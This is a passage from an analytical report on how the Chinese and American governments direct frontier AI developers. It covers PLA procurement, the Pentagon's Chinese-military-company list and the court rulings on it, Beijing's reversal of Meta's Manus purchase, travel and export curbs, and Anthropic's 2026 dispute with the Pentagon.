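The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models does not show that DeepSeek works for the PLA. Private contractors won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau found, and one of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that builds on Huawei's processors. The study mentions no contract with DeepSeek. Military researchers can use an open model without its developer's cooperation, as happened with Meta's Llama. In 2024, researchers from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science published a paper about a military chatbot they had built on Llama. Meta's licence forbade military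 use, but Meta could not stop them because they had the weights.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went beyond open-source access (Taipei Times, 2025). The claim may be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the official was anonymous and the government has not published its evidence. Better evidence would be a contract in DeepSeek's own name, DeepSeek engineers working on a military system, or PLA access to the company's unreleased models.

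Huawei's position is less clear. Cheung told Reuters that PLA contractors increasingly claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using the chips but could not confirm the trend. Contractors have to buy chips, unlike open models, but they can do so on the ordinary market, perhaps without Huawei's consent. According to CNAS, Huawei has also done research with a PLA university, including on 5G, which is much harder to do without the company's consent.

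Open models create a problem for a restraint system, however independent the firms are. DeepSeek could not keep the PLA from using its published models even if the Chinese government left the company entirely alone. It could keep a promise to withhold models from the military only for those whose weights it had not released.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of a defence law passed in 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Listed companies cannot sell to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. From 2027, Pentagon contractors will also be unable to supply certain products that include a listed company's goods, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb (2026), expected the ban on direct sales to have little immediate effect, given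 the kinds of companies on the list, though the damage to their reputations may matter more.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities, 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries, to its list of Chinese military companies (Holland & Knight, 2026). They included Alibaba, Baidu and the electric-car maker BYD. Tencent had been on the list since 2025 and was trying to get off it. An earlier version with the new names had appeared online in February but was taken down within minutes without explanation (Fortune, 2026).

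Alibaba and Baidu both rejected the Pentagon's "Chinese military company" label, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese*. Alibaba sued two weeks later. In its complaint, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), the company called the Pentagon's findings baseless in fact and law. It said that nobody on its board had "any military affiliation" and that it made its products for shops, logistics and business computing.

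The Pentagon's published grounds for listing Alibaba are an affiliation with China's industry ministry and an indirect affiliation with the agency that oversees state-owned companies, according to the summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). They do not include any sales to the PLA. The industry ministry supervises several universities that do weapons research, but it also regulates much of China's civilian technology sector, so a company's affiliation with it may or may not involve military work.

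Other public evidence deals more directly with military work, though it is old and thin. CNAS reported that Baidu had a joint laboratory with CETC, reportedly working on AI for military command. Baidu also helped run a machine-reading contest for a department of China's Central Military Commission, which was interested in using the technique for intelligence. Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres meant to promote military-civil fusion, and one of its vice-presidents had attended a conference on military big data. If these reports are right, Baidu had done more for the PLA than Alibaba.

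### What the courts found

Companies on the Pentagon's list can challenge their listing in American courts, and these cases are a rare test of the evidence. The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued in 2021, after the Pentagon listed it under an older law. A presidential order of November 2020 barred Americans from investing in companies listed under that law. The government relied largely on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award its founder had received for service to "socialism with Chinese characteristics". The judge pointed out that some 500 entrepreneurs had won the award, including the head of a baby-formula company, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. He blocked the listing, and the Pentagon soon dropped it.

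Congress has since made listings easier to defend by widening the legal test. The Pentagon can list a "military-civil fusion contributor", which includes any company that knowingly gets help from the Chinese government through science and technology programmes started by the government's military planning apparatus. In 2024 Congress extended the test to companies affiliated with the PLA or with the agency that oversees state-owned companies, and to companies that the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion", an award for leading a particular market.

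In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), a three-judge appeals panel upheld part of the Pentagon's case against the drone maker DJI in August 2026. China's economic planning agency, which has links to the military, had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that such centres receive. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received any, but the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had, and noted that the legal threshold for evidence "is not high".

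But 1,636 companies had the same recognition. DJI claimed that they included Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, none of which the Pentagon had listed. The court rejected this argument because the Pentagon had never considered those companies and did not have to search for every similar case. That rule is sensible for a busy agency, but it meant the court never considered whether the recognition distinguishes military suppliers from other companies.

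DJI has won, for now, on the most important point, which is whether it contributes to China's defense industry. The Pentagon's report had a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base", but censors had blacked out everything under the heading. The lower court supplied its own reasons from elsewhere in the record. Garcia held that a court may judge an agency only by the reasons the agency gave, and sent the question back to the lower court, which can read the classified version. Any evidence the Pentagon has that DJI helps the PLA therefore remains secret. McFaul and Bresnick have seen tenders from PLA units for DJI's drones, but many other customers want them too, and shops sell them worldwide.

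The other rulings of 2026 went against the Pentagon, for different reasons:

- A week before the DJI decision, a judge blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. He found factual deficiencies in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).
- The same appeals court that heard DJI's case ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. The Pentagon had first listed it without warning, as Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, recounts. Morgan Lewis explains that relisting Hesai violated its right to due process. A lack of due process is no evidence either way about whether the company helps the PLA.
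- On 26 October a judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction, Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, reported. It stops the Pentagon from refusing contracts to companies whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba. Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) makes clear that the ruling concerned the lobbying ban. Alibaba is still fighting the listing itself.

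The Pentagon's public evidence for its listings has often been weak when judges have examined it closely. The listings may rest on better evidence that is classified, so the rulings don't clear the companies. But being on the list is poor evidence that a company is an arm of the state, because a company can meet the legal test by receiving help from certain Chinese agencies or having ties to them, even if it makes all its own decisions.

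Most of the leading American AI developers would meet a Chinese version of the same test. It would cover any company that knowingly received help through a technology programme started by military planners. Four American developers signed agreements of roughly this kind with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025.

### What American developers sell to the Pentagon

The best-known refusal of military work by an American technology company began with a staff protest at Google. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. When the contract became public in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google leave "the business of war". Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The government did not retaliate.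 Other contractors took over the work, and Google kept competing for other Pentagon business.

The developers then dropped their objections to military work. OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies that November, a few days after news broke of the PLA researchers' chatbot. Google deleted its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. No law required these changes. The companies had commercial reasons for them, and some executives also said that democracies should lead in military AI.

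By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for military and administrative work. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to its roughly three million staff. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and the Pentagon later arranged to add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

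In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a strategy memorandum that gave Pentagon officials 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the supplier cannot restrict the military's use of a model beyond what the law already does. Before the memorandum, developers had usually applied their own usage policies to the government as well, sometimes with negotiated exceptions.

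#### The terms the developers accepted

In February 2026 xAI reportedly accepted the new standard for classified work, with no publicly known exceptions. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits. Hours after the government cut Anthropic off, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes", but the company says it also prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions of the kind used in social credit systems. The published wording is weaker. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes that policy itself. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the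 limits. After heavy criticism, the company amended the agreement within days to rule out the intentional surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI's practical protections may matter more than the wording. It said its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons themselves, that it would keep control of its safeguards, and that its engineers with security clearances would stay involved. A supplier that can see how the customer uses its model has some chance of noticing a breach. But those engineers could not tell foreign partners about classified work.

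Google reportedly reached a similar agreement in April 2026, covering "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly includes a statement that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If so, the statement about weapons expresses a shared intention that Google could do little to enforce. In 2018, Google had been able to leave Project Maven.

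An "any lawful use" clause lets the government decide how the military uses the models it has bought, but it doesn't give the government control of the whole company. OpenAI still decides which models to build and whether to renew the contract. At least until its contract ends, none of these three companies could credibly promise foreign rivals to keep its models out of every military operation.

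### Choice, dependence and duty

According to public records, the leading American developers do more direct work for their military than the leading Chinese developers do for theirs. In 2021, CNAS observed that big American technology companies were much more open about seeking defence work, while Chinese companies with customers abroad had reason to avoid it or hide it. The four American agreements of 2025 were worth up to $800 million combined. In the CSET study, the PLA notices that included a value totalled $535.5 million, spread over two years and many hundreds of suppliers.

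The comparison somewhat understates the Chinese developers' military role relative to the American developers'. The American figures are ceilings, the most that the Pentagon might spend, whereas the PLA figures are actual awards and exclude everything classified. China's military is also more secretive. The Pentagon has to sign a contract to get the best American models because they are closed. The PLA can download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's open models for free and hire a small company to adapt them, so it might use a developer's work heavily without becoming its customer.

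Frontier developers in both countries seem to depend little on the military as a buyer. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so even the full $200 million would have been less than 2% of its revenue. There is no public sign that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu gets a large part of its income from the PLA. Specialist contractors rely more on government customers. Defence contracts appear to provide a significant share of Shanxi 100 Trust's revenue, according to Cheung and Lau, and the American software company Palantir gets about half of its revenue from governments. Such companies would find it hard to refuse a request from their main customer, but nobody proposes to make them parties to an agreement on frontier AI.

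The law on supplying the military is more explicit in the United States than in China. The US Defense Production Act makes it a crime to wilfully refuse a priority defence order. China has no known law that requires companies to take part in military-civil fusion, but its National Defense Law imposes general defence obligations on everyone, and a 2010 mobilisation law lets the state requisition private property in an emergency. CNAS argues that such vague duties have done little to bring companies into defence work in ordinary times.

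Disputes between American companies and the Pentagon will probably become public. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and Anthropic's refusal in 2026 both played out in public, although the government treated the two companies very differently. No leading Chinese AI developer is known to have publicly refused a request from the PLA. The PLA may never have asked for something a developer was unwilling to give, or developers may have refused in private. Procurement records can't show which is true, but the party-state has clashed with the same companies over other matters, sometimes publicly.

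## How has Beijing directed AI firms it does not own?

Beijing directs private AI firms mostly by blocking specific actions, such as a sale, an investment or a trip abroad. Officials often give the instruction in a meeting and publish a rule later, if at all. They treated technology companies this way before AI became a priority, and the companies did not always cooperate.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

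In 2018 China's central bank backed Baihang, a new credit-scoring company meant to pool borrowers' records from the big lending apps. Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, each had a stake in it, but the Financial Times reported in 2019 that both were refusing to hand over their customers' loan data. Ant's consumer credit service did not announce that it would report to the central bank's own database until September 2021, when Ant was no longer in a position to refuse.

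Ant's troubles had begun in October 2020, when Jack Ma, who founded both Alibaba and Ant, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, which would have been the largest in history. Regulators then made Ant reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power.

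The ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York in June 2021, reportedly after the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, suggested a delay. Within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove DiDi's main app. DiDi left the New York exchange a year later. The regulator then fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and DiDi said it sincerely accepted the penalty.

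So private companies could stall over data that officials wanted, or go ahead with a listing that officials disliked. But the state could wait, and when it responded, the cost to the company far exceeded the 500,000 yuan maximum fine for withholding data under the Data Security Law.

### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research on its own. Engineers at a Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, reportedly developed the early version. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces the product's move to Singapore and its sale to Meta. A Singapore company also called Butterfly Effect became the official developer. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in spring 2025, and that summer Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees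 in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Meta bought it that month for an undisclosed price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

The case of Manus suggests that a Chinese AI firm cannot become independent of Beijing by leaving China. On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would check a deal involving Manus against rules on export controls, data transfers and outbound investment, among others. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the instruction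 as guidance, not a formal ban. The commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

On 27 April an office within the NDRC prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-line announcement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The sale had closed four months earlier and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

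The office acted under China's rules on security reviews of foreign investment, in force since 2021, which cover both direct and "indirect" investment in China. It gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to work out how an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one could qualify. Chambers points to the wording of the decision, which bans the acquisition of the "Manus project" rather than of any particular company's shares. Officials seem to have regarded the technology and the team as one continuing Chinese undertaking, wherever the company was registered. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, reaches a similar view in *The Meta-Manus deal* and thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI industry.

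Neither company could appeal, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, ruling out both lawsuits and requests for the government to reconsider. Chambers argues that companies can still bargain before the decision, because the rules let them consult officials, change the deal or accept conditions. On this view, the ban probably followed failed talks. That may be right, but if press reports are accurate, the founders could not go home to Singapore during the last weeks of any such talks.

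ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reported that Meta maintained the deal "complied fully with applicable law", but Meta gave Manus up. Meta's apps are blocked in China, yet Chinese companies spent about $18 billion on advertising with it in 2024, so it too had business to lose. On 11 August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It would delete data that certain users had generated since the purchase, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the original founding team was running the company again by September.

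Beijing did not want other companies to think they had to stay in China. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, argued that the ban on the sale did not bar AI companies from going abroad. But China has also investigated whether other AI start-ups that moved overseas broke export control laws.

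### American money

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private firms to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. The firms included Moonshot, which was trying to raise up to $1 billion, and StepFun, a model developer in Shanghai. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and mentioned no law or written order.

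Regulators also did not want ByteDance to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. It is unclear whether they had told the company. Reuters first wrote that they had, then corrected its summary of the Bloomberg report to say only that they had "decided on" the restriction.

Many Chinese start-ups have registered a holding company overseas so that foreigners can invest, and regulators had begun to restrict Hong Kong listings by such companies. StepFun, which was considering a Hong Kong listing, was already closing its overseas entities and bringing its capital back to China, a process that could take months and result in a large tax bill.

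The United States had also been restricting these investments. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 limit American investment in Chinese AI companies, and the Treasury had looked into Benchmark's stake in Manus. A Chinese developer that wanted American investors in 2026 might therefore need to satisfy both governments. Chinese funding was easier to find. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

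### Who may travel

In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign travel plans. By May 2026 the government was requiring some people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders, researchers and executives, to get approval before traveling abroad, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026).

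China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state-owned companies, some of whom must hand in their passports. Extending such controls to private companies was unusual. Officials also chose people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources did not identify the agencies involved or any law behind the requirement.

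On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. In *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese account of the story, 黃 (2026) stresses that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it covered every restricted person's family. An executive who may go abroad only while their family stays in China has a strong reason to come back.

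A published rule on leaving the country had taken effect two weeks earlier, but it does not fully explain these restrictions. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in July as Order 841. According to MLex's *China links export-control violations to exit-ban risk* (2026), the order lets officials block the departure of citizens who have broken export control or technology transfer rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from CISTEC, a Japanese body that specialises in export controls, describes the order more broadly, as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone who might threaten national security. The note also links the order to the treatment of Manus's founders.

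The order gives the government power to stop particular people from leaving, but 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, found that it adds no general requirement for approval to leave. Bloomberg described approvals that researchers who have broken no law need before taking a holiday. These must therefore rest on some other authority, or simply on the fact that few people would ignore the instruction.

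These restrictions would matter a good deal if AI companies negotiated their own agreements, because some of the people best placed to speak for DeepSeek might need their government's permission to attend talks abroad.

### Who may have the models

The commerce ministry led the summer talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models, and NDRC officials also attended. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which cited three people familiar with the discussions. The talks covered both closed and more open models, including some not yet released. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund AI start-ups and of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

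Two of the sources said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit software vulnerabilities against China. In May, legal experts at a roundtable had already proposed a tiered system. Developers would simply file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary.

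On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The existing catalogue covers little AI beyond items such as speech technology for Chinese and minority languages. Beijing used the catalogue against a private firm in August 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms while ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business. The addition gave the government a say over the sale.

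Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises Yuyuan Tantian's explanation of the draft. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", the next category. It would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. For large models, the catalogue sets thresholds of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable. The last threshold is awkward for developers because whether a model meets it could change depending on what rivals release.

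The draft was milder than the summer talks had suggested. Foreigners could keep using even restricted models through apps, websites and APIs (connections that let other software query a model). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company transferred the technology or installed it on servers abroad, and that open-source releases would get automatic licences. American officials were stricter in June, when they treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's models as an export.

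Companies that sell abroad may have talked officials out of a broader ban, as the bargaining Cheng and Lim describe would suggest. Officials may equally have decided on their own that Chinese models' popularity overseas was worth keeping. Published accounts identify who attended the meetings but don't report what the companies argued.

Under the proposal, companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this. The draft had come out only six days earlier, and public comments were open for more than three more weeks. Both companies already had users abroad, and anyone could download DeepSeek's published models. If the announcement is accurate, two leading developers had sought permission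 for something they were already doing, under rules not yet final.

The draft would still allow outside safety testing. A foreign evaluator could query a Chinese model online, but a developer would probably have to go through the export controls before giving the evaluator a copy of a restricted model's weights.

### Queries sent to Claude

In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude. It counted more than 23 million such requests from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some of the requests contained names, email addresses and confidential business information.

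The Cyberspace Administration then reportedly began examining whether the two companies had exposed sensitive data to a foreign model. It had summoned the heads of several leading Chinese AI laboratories but focused on these two. The evidence for the inquiry is thin. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, attributes the claim to the technology site Gizmodo and cites no law, finding or penalty. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with both companies.

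If the accusation is true, it is evidence against the idea that these developers simply carry out state policy. Beijing has spent years tightening control over data leaving China, yet two of the country's best-known AI companies would have been sending users' conversations to an American rival, presumably to improve their own products. But officials may have known about the practice and not minded until Anthropic made it public.

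### Whose aims prevailed?

Officials used an established legal procedure for the Manus order and proposed a published rule for exports. In the other four cases, the reports identify no specific law.

| Measure in 2026 | Body | Legal basis | Companies' known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the Manus sale | NDRC's security review office | Foreign investment security review | Meta defended the deal; the companies separated |
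| Approval for American capital | NDRC and other agencies | None reported | StepFun was closing its overseas entities; no comment from Moonshot |
| Approval for foreign travel | Unnamed agencies | None reported | No comment from Alibaba or DeepSeek |
| Talks on foreign access to models | Commerce ministry, with the NDRC | None; still under discussion | Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended; no comment |
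| Inquiry into queries sent to Claude | Cyberspace Administration | None reported | None reported |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Commerce and science ministries | Draft changes to the export catalogue | DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered early |

None of these reports describes a company that openly refused an instruction or sued over one. The law is part of the reason. Manus and Meta had no right to go to court. If officials told a company in a meeting to turn down American money, it would have no written decision to challenge. The Supreme People's Court has also instructed judges that the Administrative Procedure Law, the statute Huawei's rebuttal to Clarke relied on, does not cover "administrative guidance", so an official could avoid a lawsuit by not calling an instruction an order.

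Before the crackdown, a large private Chinese technology company could openly challenge part of the state and succeed. In January 2015 the State Administration for Industry and Commerce, then a market regulator, published a report accusing Alibaba of tolerating fake goods on its shopping sites. Alibaba publicly accused one of the regulator's officials of misconduct and said it would file a formal complaint. Within days the regulator had taken the report down and described it as the minutes of a meeting, with no legal force. The dispute was over counterfeit goods, however, and did not involve national security.

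The events of 2026 are good evidence for the view that Chinese AI firms are arms of the state. Manus had a foreign headquarters, foreign investors and an American owner, and Beijing still got its way. DeepSeek, whose offices and staff are in China, has much less protection from Beijing.

Yet these firms had aims of their own, which officials thought strong enough to need overriding. Officials would not have needed to forbid a sale unless the founders might make it, and Manus's founders did want to join an American company. Nor would they have needed to restrict researchers' travel unless some might leave, or to limit American capital unless companies such as Moonshot might take it.

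The two readings are compatible because one is about what the companies want and the other is about who wins when they disagree with the state. A restraint system depends more on who wins. On foreign takeovers, American investment and key employees' travel, leading Chinese developers came close to being arms of the state in 2026. This evidence doesn't show that officials decide which models these companies train or how they test them. Such control could exist without appearing in the evidence, as could cases in which a company privately persuaded officials to drop a plan.

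Nearly all of the 2026 measures were meant to keep companies, their staff, their technology or their users' data in China or under Chinese control. A Chinese developer that promised to share its weights with foreign inspectors might therefore need permission to do so. None of the measures ordered a developer to train a more powerful model or to stop training one, so a developer that promised to pause a training run would not obviously break any of them. But if Beijing wanted the run to continue, officials could press the developer to resume it by using their power to approve its founders' travel and its American investors.

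## What happened when an American AI firm refused its government?

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the US military. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts. One court ruled that the government had punished it unlawfully, while the other upheld part of the punishment. Since no leading Chinese AI developer is known to have done anything similar, this dispute is the best available evidence of what happens when a frontier AI firm refuses its home state.

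### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In lethal autonomous warfare, a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself.

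The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and chose it for one of the AI agreements of July 2025. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil website, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. From December until early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

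Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly for the same reason, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with.

In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed more about whether a supplier could forbid certain uses of Claude than about what the military should do with it.

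### Deadline, refusal and ban

On 24 February Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from certain government systems on security grounds, or use the Defense Production Act. The first option would treat the company as a danger to national security, and the second would treat it as essential.

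Two days later, Amodei publicly replied that he accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing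 power.

Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and called the company a "hostile party". Yet on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

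The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies had already begun to stop using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what would happen to them if they kept using Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected that, if all the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026.

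Anthropic made these forecasts itself, for a lawsuit, and a judge suspended most of the measures before anyone could test the forecasts. But even if the forecasts are only roughly right, they show that the government could hurt Anthropic much more by frightening away its other customers than by ending its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $200 million over two years.

### Two statutes and two courts

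Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to actions taken under the newer one, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in San Francisco.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | 2010 | 2018 |
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
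| **Conduct** | Sabotage, malicious functions or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| **Early ruling** | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April |
| **Main ruling** | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

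#### San Francisco: punishment for criticism

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, and she did not make it keep using Claude. She ruled on the wider measures, finding that nothing in section 3252 let Hegseth keep Anthropic out of other agencies or order every defence contractor to stop dealing with it.

She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael's memo warned of "backdoors", but Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is on a military system. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By the end of the case the government had conceded that Claude was no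 riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining objection was that it could not trust Anthropic.

Lin thought this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael's memo counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. To win, the government had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not shown this. She pointed to Michael's email of 4 March, and to talks in April between Amodei and White House officials about collaborating on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Neither made sense if officials really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

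Anthropic also won on due process, because the government had given it no chance to respond before imposing the measures and had not shown that the matter was urgent.

#### Washington: "manipulate" and "deny"

The Washington case went worse for Anthropic from the start. In April, when the United States was at war with Iran, the judges declined to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

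Much of the case concerned the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". The 2018 Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so "manipulate" should cover only conduct as underhand as the other acts listed. On that reading, a company that openly writes its limits into a contract would not be a supply chain risk.

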